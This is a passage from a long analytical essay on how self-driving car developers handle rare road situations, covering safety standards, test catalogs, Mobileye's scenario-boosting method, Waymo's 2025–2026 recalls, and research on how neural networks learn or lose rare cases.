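A larger fleet encounters rare events more often because it drives more miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will encounter an event that happens once per 100 million miles about every six months. A fleet ten times as large will encounter it about every two and a half weeks. The risk per mile stays the same unless the company also moves into new cities, where the mix of situations is different. But the public sees the number of incidents, and Koopman attributes some of the growing concern in 2026 to this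 increase in exposure.

A larger fleet also discovers surprises faster. Koopman's second fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter half of its 100,000 kinds of surprise. At Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week, that would take over 300 years. A fleet that did all the driving in the United States, nearly 3 trillion miles a year, would do it in a little over a week. Both fleets would encounter the same number of unsafe surprises along the way. Even if engineers could fix each kind the moment it first appeared, either fleet would encounter about 50,000 unsafe surprises before its failure rate fell by half.

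## What lists of known cases can and cannot do

After a fleet encounters an unexpected situation, developers can add it to a list and then write a rule for it, turn it into a test, or collect training examples of it.

To handle a road worker holding a stop sign, a rule might keep the car stopped for as long as a person in a high-visibility vest is showing it the sign. The rule works the first time the car meets such a worker, needs no recordings, and is short enough for engineers to check by reading it. It covers every such worker in any weather, provided the perception software reports both the vest and the sign. But the rule does not apply if the worker has no vest on, and it may apply when it shouldn't if a worker in a vest is carrying the sign back to a truck.

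A test of a known scene shows whether one version of the software can handle that scene with one exact set of speeds, distances and other values. Engineers can repeat the test after every update to check whether an old fault has returned. The test doesn't change how the car drives, and its result applies to other speeds and distances only if engineers have separate reasons to expect similar cases to turn out the same way.

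Training examples can improve the car's handling of scenes that nobody listed. A network trained on thousands of workers with signs may also respond correctly to a worker with a flag. But it may instead have learned that a hand-held sign matters only when orange cones are nearby. Engineers don't choose which unlisted scenes the network will handle correctly, so they have to find out by testing, which requires them to think of ways a scene could differ from the examples.

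### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, a car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers cases in which a car does something dangerous even though nothing is broken. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's model of these failures. A component has a weakness that does no harm until a triggering condition sets it off. The component then gives a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously.

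In one example, a car meets an unfamiliar road sign that requires it to stop. The network never trained on similar signs, so it fails to recognize this one and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the car stops anyway and the error causes no hazard.

Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

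| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The car yields to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | The car would yield to a stilt walker, though nobody has tried it |
| **Hazardous** | Low sun hides traffic lights from the camera | The car would miss a child in a costume that nobody has tried |

Testing and analysis move scenarios from the right-hand column to the left. Engineers then redesign the system, or narrow its operational design domain, until the known hazardous scenarios are no longer hazardous or their risk is acceptably low. They repeat this cycle. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the developer must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

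ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* doesn't depend on a complete list of scenarios. It has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on unknown ones. Abrecht and colleagues add that developers must monitor the cars in use, both to check their estimate of the remaining risk and to find new risks as the world changes. Developers can't get that estimate from a list of known cases, so they need driving that exposes the car to whatever comes along.

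In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)*, Koopman approves of this method's shift from counting miles driven to measuring the share of edge cases covered, but notes that nobody knows what all the edge cases are. Without knowing how many there are, a developer can't calculate that share. A developer who has dealt with 950 of 1,000 listed cases has covered 95 percent of the list. If another 1,000 cases exist, that is 47.5 percent of all cases, and if another 100,000 exist, it is less than 1 percent.

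### Official test catalogs

Government testers have to keep their lists of cases short enough to run. *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, compares several of these lists. EU rules from 2022 set a minimum of about ten scenarios, and manufacturers must add more until they have covered all reasonably foreseeable critical situations. In 2018, the US road safety agency NHTSA published about 50 testable cases, derived from the events that typically come before a crash.

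Germany was the first country with a national law for cars that drive themselves within a defined area. Bogdoll and colleagues report that manufacturers there have to demonstrate safety using a catalog of test scenarios. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026, gives the details. One requirement, which the EU rules share, applies when a vehicle cuts into the car's lane. It uses a formula based on the difference in speed to set the shortest time to collision at which the car still has to avoid a crash. A requirement like this covers a continuous range of cut-ins, but no other situations.

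ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), an international framework for scenario-based testing, covers only limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. That leaves out places like crosswalks and farmers markets. The standard also has an annex on constrained random testing, in which engineers draw scenarios at random within set limits to find critical ones they didn't know about.

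DGITM warns against treating a pass on any finite list as proof of safety. That would make the regulator responsible for having picked the right scenarios, whereas the law makes the manufacturer responsible for considering everything reasonably foreseeable. The ministry proposes using the list to look for oversights instead. If a manufacturer has overlooked a common scenario that its domain includes, the regulator has good reason to suspect that it has overlooked others. A short list is suitable for this because it only has to be representative, not complete. A complete list would be hard to produce anyway. At a seminar the ministry held in September 2024, specialists thought of scenarios that went beyond the existing lists.

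DGITM suggests that manufacturers derive tests from a family of scenarios by identifying its most severe cases, on the reasoning that a safe response to those would ensure a safe response to all the milder ones. Relying on this is risky, because most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not behave so regularly. An earlier French document, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, says that if the selection is good, an assessment on every scenario the car might meet would not be much worse than the assessment on the selected ones. Checking this directly would require running every scenario.

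The newest international rules rely less on a catalog of known cases. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a draft, says the rules center on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft set no numerical performance thresholds. In minutes that GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

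Assessors still run tests, but they choose scenarios to suit the particular system, its domain and the claims in its safety case, according to a proposed explanation of the rules on GlobalAutoRegs. A European Commission proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have assessors judge coverage by looking at operating conditions, driving skills, scenario categories and traffic rules together, because none of these alone can robustly document coverage.

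In early December 2026, one of the two legal texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force. The United Nations notified the participating countries on July 30 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect around January 30, 2027. The other text is a global technical regulation, which changes national law only where a country adopts it. Sidley expects that the United States almost certainly won't adopt it.

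### Sorting corner cases into levels

An ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and the relations between them, can make gaps in a list easier to see. Bogdoll and colleagues' ontology includes vocabulary for describing scenarios to a simulator and a set of corner-case levels, which they took from earlier researchers. The lowest levels cover sensor problems, such as a dead pixel or dirt on the lens. The next levels cover unfamiliar surroundings, such as another country's roads, and single unexpected objects, such as an animal. Higher levels cover familiar things in a misleading arrangement, such as people pictured on a billboard, and events that unfold over time, such as someone breaking a traffic rule.

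A team that sorts its list this way might notice that it has 400 entries for strange objects and none for dirty lenses. But each level is only a heading, and a person still has to supply the details. "Someone breaks a traffic rule" doesn't specify which rule, how it is broken, or what the car should do.

Rahmani and colleagues call these methods knowledge-driven, because experts use their understanding of traffic to work out what might go wrong. Experts can use them to identify a case before it has appeared in any crash record or training set, which is impossible when searching recorded data. But the methods are limited to what the experts can imagine, and the kangaroo and the articulated bus show how easily engineers can overlook something ordinary.

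### Why passing says little about the rest

If engineers keep running the same tests and fixing what fails until everything passes, a pass is guaranteed. As Koopman and colleagues explained in 2019, the software is then free only of the bugs that those tests can find. Other bugs may remain, including some that a slightly different situation would trigger. The software tester Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, because spraying a field kills the insects that are vulnerable to the spray and leaves the rest.

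Running more simulated miles doesn't solve this problem, because a simulator contains only what somebody has put into it. In Koopman's example, a car could go around one simulated block a billion times and never meet anything odd.

The rate at which new cases appear is better evidence, but people can misread it. If engineers keep fixing the failures in a fixed set of simulations, new failures eventually stop, however dangerous the car is outside that set. In ordinary driving, a falling rate means that the remaining surprises are rarer, which is progress, but there may still be many kinds of them, and they may still happen too often. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, after a million miles without a surprise, the true rate could still be nearly 300 times a target of one per 100 million miles.

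Human drivers get a license after a short test, and DGITM notes that the Netherlands has advocated a similar approach for automated cars. An examiner may watch a candidate for less than an hour, with no dinosaur costumes, floods or police officers waving cars through red lights. The test can leave these out because a 17-year-old has spent years learning that a child in a costume is still a child and that water can be deep, so it only has to sample the driving skills the candidate has recently added. Software can learn to merge and park from recordings without acquiring that background, so doing well on the same test is weaker evidence that it can handle what the test left out.

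A driving test is still useful for machines because it can expose a system that lacks basic skills. After many millions of miles, a particular system's record can also provide some of the assurance that examiners take for granted in people.

### Mobileye's case for naming failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), two of the Mobileye researchers behind the RSS distance formulas, make the best case for listing in *Driving The Long Tail*. They agree with the critics that rare situations together dominate the risk and that simply collecting more data is too slow. But they reach the opposite conclusion from Koopman, writing that the tail "is enumerable once you have the right semantic tools".

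If a network's error falls in proportion to N^−α, where N is the amount of training data and α = 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the error by only about a fifth. Reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 10⁴, would require (10⁴)^(1/0.1), or 10⁴⁰, times as much data. No company could collect that much data or build a network large enough to use it.

The factor depends heavily on the exponent. It is about 2 × 10¹³ with α = 0.3 and only 10,000 with α = 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla study of language models for exponents below 0.1, but its fitted exponents were nearer 0.3. Neither exponent was measured on driving, and a network's average error in training is not a crash rate. The 10⁴⁰ estimate is best read as an illustration of how badly scaling could go.

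A companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), gives a reason to expect a small exponent. It analyzes a small artificial network. Nine-tenths of the training examples show one common situation in which two actions are equally right, and the recorded choice between them is random. The rest are rare examples with one right answer each. Over T training steps, a rare example of probability p pushes the network in the right direction about pT times. Meanwhile, the random choices in the common situation push it back and forth, adding noise of about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The correct pushes outweigh the noise when T reaches about 1/(dp²), so an example that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps to learn.

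The effect on total error depends on how quickly frequencies fall along the tail. If the i-th most common example has a frequency proportional to i^−1.25, the error shrinks as T^−0.1, as in the first calculation. If frequencies fall as i^−2, the error shrinks as T^−0.25, and the factor of 10⁴⁰ becomes 10¹⁶. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not estimate how quickly frequencies fall in driving.

In their model, the right answer to each rare example can also be an independent coin toss, so nothing the network learns about one can help it with another. The derivation therefore shows how slowly a network learns when rare cases have nothing in common, but real ones often share a lot, and Mobileye's own remedy depends on this.

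### Training on the worst named scenario

The remedy, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scenario boosting, changes what training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples. If a car always fails to respond to a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, and one in 10 million examples shows such a scene, the failure adds only 10⁻⁷ to the average failure rate, so training puts almost no weight on correcting it.

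One alternative is to minimize the largest error on any single example. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, had earlier contrasted methods of this kind with ordinary training. With driving data, however, a single mislabeled image could dominate the whole process. Scenario boosting therefore takes the worst case over scenarios and an average within each one:

min over θ of [ max over s in S of the average error on examples from G(s) ]

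θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, S is the set of named scenarios, and G(s) produces variations of scenario s. The fallen motorcyclist now counts as a scenario with a 100 percent failure rate, even if it rarely occurs. One bad label among thousands of variations makes little difference.

Assume that training reduces the failure rate in every named scenario to at most δ, and that the variations used in training resemble what happens on the road. If a share q of driving falls outside all the named scenarios and the car fails there at a rate r, its total failure rate is at most δ + qr. Scenario boosting reduces δ, but it reduces qr only if developers name more scenarios or if the training also helps with unnamed ones. Because the boosting formula ignores how often each scenario occurs, it can also lead developers to work on an airplane on the road when a more common problem is causing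 more harm.

Mobileye has built an AI agent called Meteor to find scenarios that a driving network handles badly. It searches an index of millions of hours of driving, in which a vision-language model has described every clip in about 120 words and scored it for properties such as rarity and visibility. Meteor examines a failure on the training data, proposes a cause, and searches the index for other scenes where that cause is present. It then runs the driving network on them. If the network does significantly worse on those scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the scenes on for training. If the index has too few such scenes, a generator makes synthetic ones and varies the light and weather.

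In the essay's main example, the network had trouble with people whose head, torso and legs were not all visible. Meteor's proposed explanation covered legs behind a barrier, bulky clothing and people partly outside the picture, and its searches included "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person". A class like this is much more useful than an entry for each incident. It might well include the child in the dinosaur costume, even though nobody had listed dinosaur costumes. Sorting failures by cause also helps because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, very different conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different repairs. An entry labeled only "missed a pedestrian" would group those conditions together.

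### Can developers name the classes in time?

Meteor starts with failures, so it names a class only after the network has failed on it. Because these failures happen on recorded data, Mobileye can find a weakness before it causes a crash. This works only if the recordings contain at least one correctly labeled instance. A recording from before shared scooters existed can't reveal a problem with them. If the labels record only objects, Meteor may not register a failure when a car correctly detects every stall in a farmers market but drives through anyway.

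The claim that the tail is enumerable also depends partly on a definition. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name. Failures it can't name therefore aren't counted, and the reproducible errors are enumerable whatever the road is like. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) concedes that cars face "effectively infinite variation" and says that Meteor doesn't pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur. Ignoring any one of them is sensible, but if a great many each happen once, together they could still make up a large share of the risk.

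An enumerable set can still be infinite. The whole numbers, for example, can be listed in order, but the list never ends. Mobileye's approach works only if the classes are broad enough that a manageable number of them covers most of the risk, and narrow enough that training on some members of a class improves performance on the others. The hidden-legs example suggests that such classes exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

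Mobileye has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells driver-assistance systems, is developing self-driving ones, and announced Meteor and its scenario generator on the day the essays appeared. It also receives data daily from more than 8 million vehicles, which gives it an advantage if success depends on searching large collections of recordings. The essays and the announcement explain how the tools work and show examples, but they don't report failure rates before and after training, the number of classes found, or any results on classes that the developers held back from training.

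Those last results would be the most informative. Mobileye could name 100 classes, train on 50 of them and measure the change in the other 50. It could also publish how many new classes Meteor finds in each successive million miles of driving and how often each one occurs. If both the number of new classes and their combined frequency fell quickly, the tail would be manageable in practice, even though nobody had reached the end of it.

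## What happened when Waymo repaired known failures

Waymo's recalls show what can happen after a company identifies and repairs a class of failure. Waymo filed the five recalls in the table between December 2025 and November 2026. It owns all the cars, so it makes the repairs itself by installing new software or changing where and when the cars may drive. The recall is its formal notice to NHTSA.

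| Filed | Failure | Vehicles | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, installed in November |
| May 2026 | Entering floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operating procedures |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
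| November 2026 | Mishandling officers' hand signals | 4,488 | New software, installed by November 6 |

The vehicle numbers differ because each recall covers the cars that had the fault at the time. The June recall includes only cars that could use freeways without a driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for both November recalls, which is apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the November number at 3,871, but that is the June figure.

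### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. They must stay stopped until the bus has finished loading or unloading. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo later traced this to one of its own software updates. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Those features had not caused this problem before, but a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear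 the road.

The car had recognized the bus and begun to yield to it. Yielding to a loading bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible. The failure came from a conflict between these behaviors that appeared only after engineers changed a third part of the software.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and 17. With the correction, staying stopped for the bus took priority over clearing the way. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars were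 then better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In the meantime, Waymo had spent four hours collecting data on seven district buses of different makes.

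The first 19 violations averaged about 1.5 a week. The next five came over nearly nine weeks, or about 0.9 per school week if about three of those weeks were holidays. The drop fits Waymo's claim of a "material improvement", quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, but with so few violations, it could easily be due to chance.

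The fault Waymo described was probably not the only one. The company linked 12 citations to it, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet established. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). The August software release can't have caused any of those that happened before it.

The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes one of the later violations, on December 19, when a Waymo car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

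The violation of January 12 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and a fifth human driver followed.

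The software had stopped correctly, but remote assistance then gave it the wrong answer, which led to a violation. Remote assistance is supposed to cover what the software can't handle. NHTSA had asked Waymo in early December to explain what part remote assistants played around school buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the repair. The repair may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, whereas Waymo's cars had been driving with the correction for about a year. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. This suggests that later changes worked better than the first, although the period includes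 a summer holiday and districts without bus cameras may miss violations.

Waymo's cars were already handling most school buses correctly. The company told Education Week that they encounter thousands of school buses every week. If 2,000 of those encounters involve a stopped bus, a fleet that behaves correctly 99.9 percent of the time will still break the law twice a week. The district's comparison with human drivers, 98 percent of whom did not receive a second citation, is unfair to Waymo because one person meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does. But the comparison does show that the public expects a driver who has been caught once not to do it again.

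### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned freeway roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride in May his car sped up past construction signs and lights and police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

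In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the cars did not recognize the construction zone, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo's repair improved its cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which should reduce the harm if the car has entered by mistake. Waymo also changed its operating procedures so that staff could better identify planned roadworks and give more remote help to cars inside them. The company installed the software between June 16 and 29, and its cars began returning to freeways on June 25, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

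Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* covers the state's response. In early November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were driving ahead of traffic to slow or hold it back (a traffic break). Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

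On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and on November 19 it filed the recall for closed lanes. At the end of November it was still working on a software remedy.

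Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but the June repair did not solve the problem. There were 13 incidents within 38 days in April and May, before the repair, and 11 within 40 days in October and November, after it. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo had more cars by then and had expanded its California service area in August. People outside the company would need the number of freeway miles, or preferably the number of closures the cars passed correctly, to know whether the repair reduced the rate of failure.

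The 13 incidents in spring fell on only three dates, so several cars may have made the same mistake at the same closure. If so, the recordings vary little. Seven recordings of cars passing between cones on one night may do little to help the software handle a closure with different equipment on another road.

The repair may not have covered the traffic break on Interstate 280. Part of the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car did not detect this, the improvement would not have applied. Waymo has not said whether this happened.

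### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

As with the first school-bus fault, the car detected the hazard but then took the wrong action. Waymo has not explained why the type of road made a difference. The planner may have weighed the danger of the water against the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped in fast traffic. If so, the engineers had set the threshold between slowing and stopping wrongly for this road.

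Waymo's same-day repair used weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain, but it did not change how the software responds to water. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

Narrowing the domain avoids having to list every kind of flood, but someone still has to predict where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April limits evidently had not kept them away from all floodwater. The freeway restriction is much easier to enforce because a map shows which roads are freeways, while a street that was dry when the car set out can flood within minutes. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane.

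### Repairs that seem to have held

Successful repairs don't make the news, so any collection of well-known failures will make find-and-fix look worse than it is. Waymo's fix for the first school-bus fault may have worked. Its engineers found a specific conflict and reversed its priorities, and nobody has shown that the same conflict caused a later violation. The January 12 failure came from a human's answer. But the broader expectation that the cars would now stop properly for school buses was clearly wrong.

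Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, so three came before the school-bus recall. CBS News does not include any of those three earlier faults in its list of recurring problems. This is weak evidence that the earlier repairs lasted, since a fault could return without anyone reporting it. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, so its repairs and updates as a whole have not made the cars more dangerous.

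It is too early to judge the repair for hand signals, which Waymo finished installing on November 6. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying a police officer until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Why the same classes kept failing

Waymo's filings document some of the causes. The company describes conflicting priorities in its school-bus recall and gives them as a possible cause of the May construction-zone incidents. It also says the cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closures. Human error is documented for the January 12 school-bus violation, but not for the other violations.

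The school-bus recall also documents a harmful software update. Engineers changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and an older feature that had been harmless around stopped school buses began to cause violations. This supports the argument's fourth premise, that work on one part of a system can damage its handling of something else. However, Waymo describes an interaction between two components, not a network forgetting what it had learned, and no public document attributes any of these failures to forgetting.

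Each class plausibly contains more variants than the engineers prepared for, but this is not documented. A closed freeway lane may have a sign at the ramp, a row of cones or a line of patrol cars in front of it. School buses differ in their lights, and a car can approach one from behind, from the opposite direction or from a side street. Waymo chose to record buses of several makes and with several light patterns, which suggests that its engineers suspected a problem of this kind. But the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin violations, and NHTSA's new inquiry is meant partly to find out what caused the incidents after the repair.

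A related possible explanation, equally unproven, is that the data was unrepresentative. A four-hour session with seven buses can provide many examples of lights and stop arms, but it is less likely to reproduce a dark morning when children are crossing and other drivers are ignoring the bus. If the remaining failures depend on what is happening around the bus, pictures of more buses will not help much.

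The first school-bus failure is evidence against blaming end-to-end training, which Koopman suspects makes bad behavior harder to correct. Waymo's system has separate components, and within about six weeks of the first known incident its engineers had found the conflict, written a correction and begun installing it. They could hardly have done so if the behavior had been impossible to trace. Waymo has not published enough detail about the later failures for outsiders to judge whether end-to-end training was to blame for them.

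None of these explanations depends on the situations being rare. Waymo's cars meet school buses every school day, and roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving. The company had identified both classes of situation and recorded its failures, and regulators were watching the results, but its first repairs still left failures in both classes. This is good evidence for the third premise, that a system can handle the listed cases correctly and still fail on unlisted ones, even within the same class.

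Waymo's best-known failures keep falling under the same few headings, which is not evidence that the number of classes is unbounded. If a fleet faced an endless supply of equally rare classes, most of its failures should be of new kinds, as with the 100,000 surprises in Koopman's second fleet. Waymo's pattern would also fit a fairly short list of difficult classes, each of which takes several rounds of repair. But the headings are broad, and regulators and journalists chose them. If the ramp signs in Phoenix, the cones in the Bay Area and the patrol cars on Interstate 280 each needed a separate repair, they are three kinds of failure to the engineers, even though the public sees one problem with freeways.

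## How training a deep network can lose rare cases

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether forgetting contributed to its repeated failures. But researchers have measured forgetting in networks they can inspect, and their results are relevant to the argument's fourth premise, that a fix for one case can fail or can make the system handle another case worse.

People use "forgetting" for three different problems. A network may never have learned a rare case. It may have learned the case and then lost it while training on something else. Or a large model with broad knowledge from the web may lose some of that knowledge when developers fine-tune it (train it further) on driving data.

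Engineers can tell these problems apart by testing the network on the rare case throughout training. Its score on the case never rises if it never learned the case, but rises and then falls if later training overwrote what it learned. To detect a loss of general knowledge, engineers have to test the model before they fine-tune it, because its score may be highest at that point.

### Why networks learn common cases first

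Rare cases have little influence on ordinary training because they add little to the average error and most batches contain none of them. If one frame in 10,000 shows a pedestrian in a costume and each batch has 256 frames, only about one batch in forty contains such a frame.

A rare case would be at a disadvantage even if every adjustment used the whole dataset. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain why with a deliberately simple model in which each class of example has its own weight. Let π be the class's share of the data and w₀ the weight's initial distance from its correct value. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the average error. With a step size of α, the distance after t steps is

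wₜ = (1 − απ)ᵗ w₀

If α is 1, the weight for a class that makes up half of the data gets about 1,000 times closer to its correct value in ten steps. The weight for a class that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway. Developers can't fix this by taking larger steps, because steps large enough for the rare class would make training unstable for the common one.

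To test this on a real network, Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 classes of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the added classes, although they made up half of the data. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) later proved that plain gradient descent can't avoid this slow progress in a minimal model with many rare classes.

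Adam, a training method commonly used for large language models, largely removes the handicap. It divides each weight's adjustment by the typical size of that weight's recent adjustments, so π mostly cancels out. In the digit experiment, Adam made progress on both the common and the rare classes. But these results concern errors on the training images, and a network that fits five pictures of a costume can still fail on a sixth. In a real network, unlike in the simple model, classes share weights, so what the network learns from ordinary pedestrians can also help it with costumed ones.

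Developers can also give rare examples more weight in the average. Kunstner and colleagues found that this can speed up plain gradient descent, but they note that it changes the training objective. If a one-in-10,000 frame counts 10,000 times as much as each other frame, it outweighs the other 255 frames in its batch combined by about 39 to 1. A single wrong label could then badly distort training, and the car might learn to brake for anything that vaguely resembles a costume. Mobileye's scenario boosting concentrates training on the named scenario where the system performs worst, but it reduces the effect of any one wrong label by averaging over many variations of each scenario.

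### Learning from a single example

A network can sometimes learn a rare case from a single example by memorizing it. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that networks have to do this to get close to the best possible accuracy on data with a long tail. Suppose 1,000 unusual kinds of scene each make up 1/100,000 of driving, and a company trains on 100,000 scenes. About 370 of those kinds will appear exactly once. A network that memorizes these single examples has a chance of responding correctly when a similar scene comes up, but one that treats them as noise will probably mishandle those kinds of scene, which together make up 0.37 percent of driving.

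Whether memorizing helps depends on the data. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image an extra, random label. A network can reproduce these labels only if it retains details of individual images, so its success at this task measures memorization. Training networks to suppress this ability raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, another image collection. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset contains too few examples of some patterns, as is usually the case with rare driving scenes.

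Memorized examples can also help with combinations that the network has never seen. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for a linear model, in which the effects of separate features add up. The model can predict the result of combining two rare features even if each appeared only once in training, and never together. The expected squared error grows only in proportion to the number of rare features and the amount of noise in the training labels.

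They then tried neural networks on a task with the same structure. Each input was three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to add the digits. Nines were the rarest digit in training, and most test cases contained combinations that had never appeared there. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results still did well, while one that processed all three images as a single picture did much worse. The researchers then added characters that each appeared only once in training. The network with separate processing could handle two of them together, but only if the training settings had allowed it to memorize the individual characters.

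This is evidence that a network doesn't need a training example of every rare combination. A network that has seen one flooded street and one costumed child might cope with a costumed child on a flooded street. But new combinations are unusually easy to handle in the digit task, because a nine adds nine to the total whatever is next to it. A stop sign's meaning depends on whether it is on a post, in a road worker's hand or on a T-shirt, so a driving network also has to learn how one feature changes the meaning of another.

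### How later training overwrites a case

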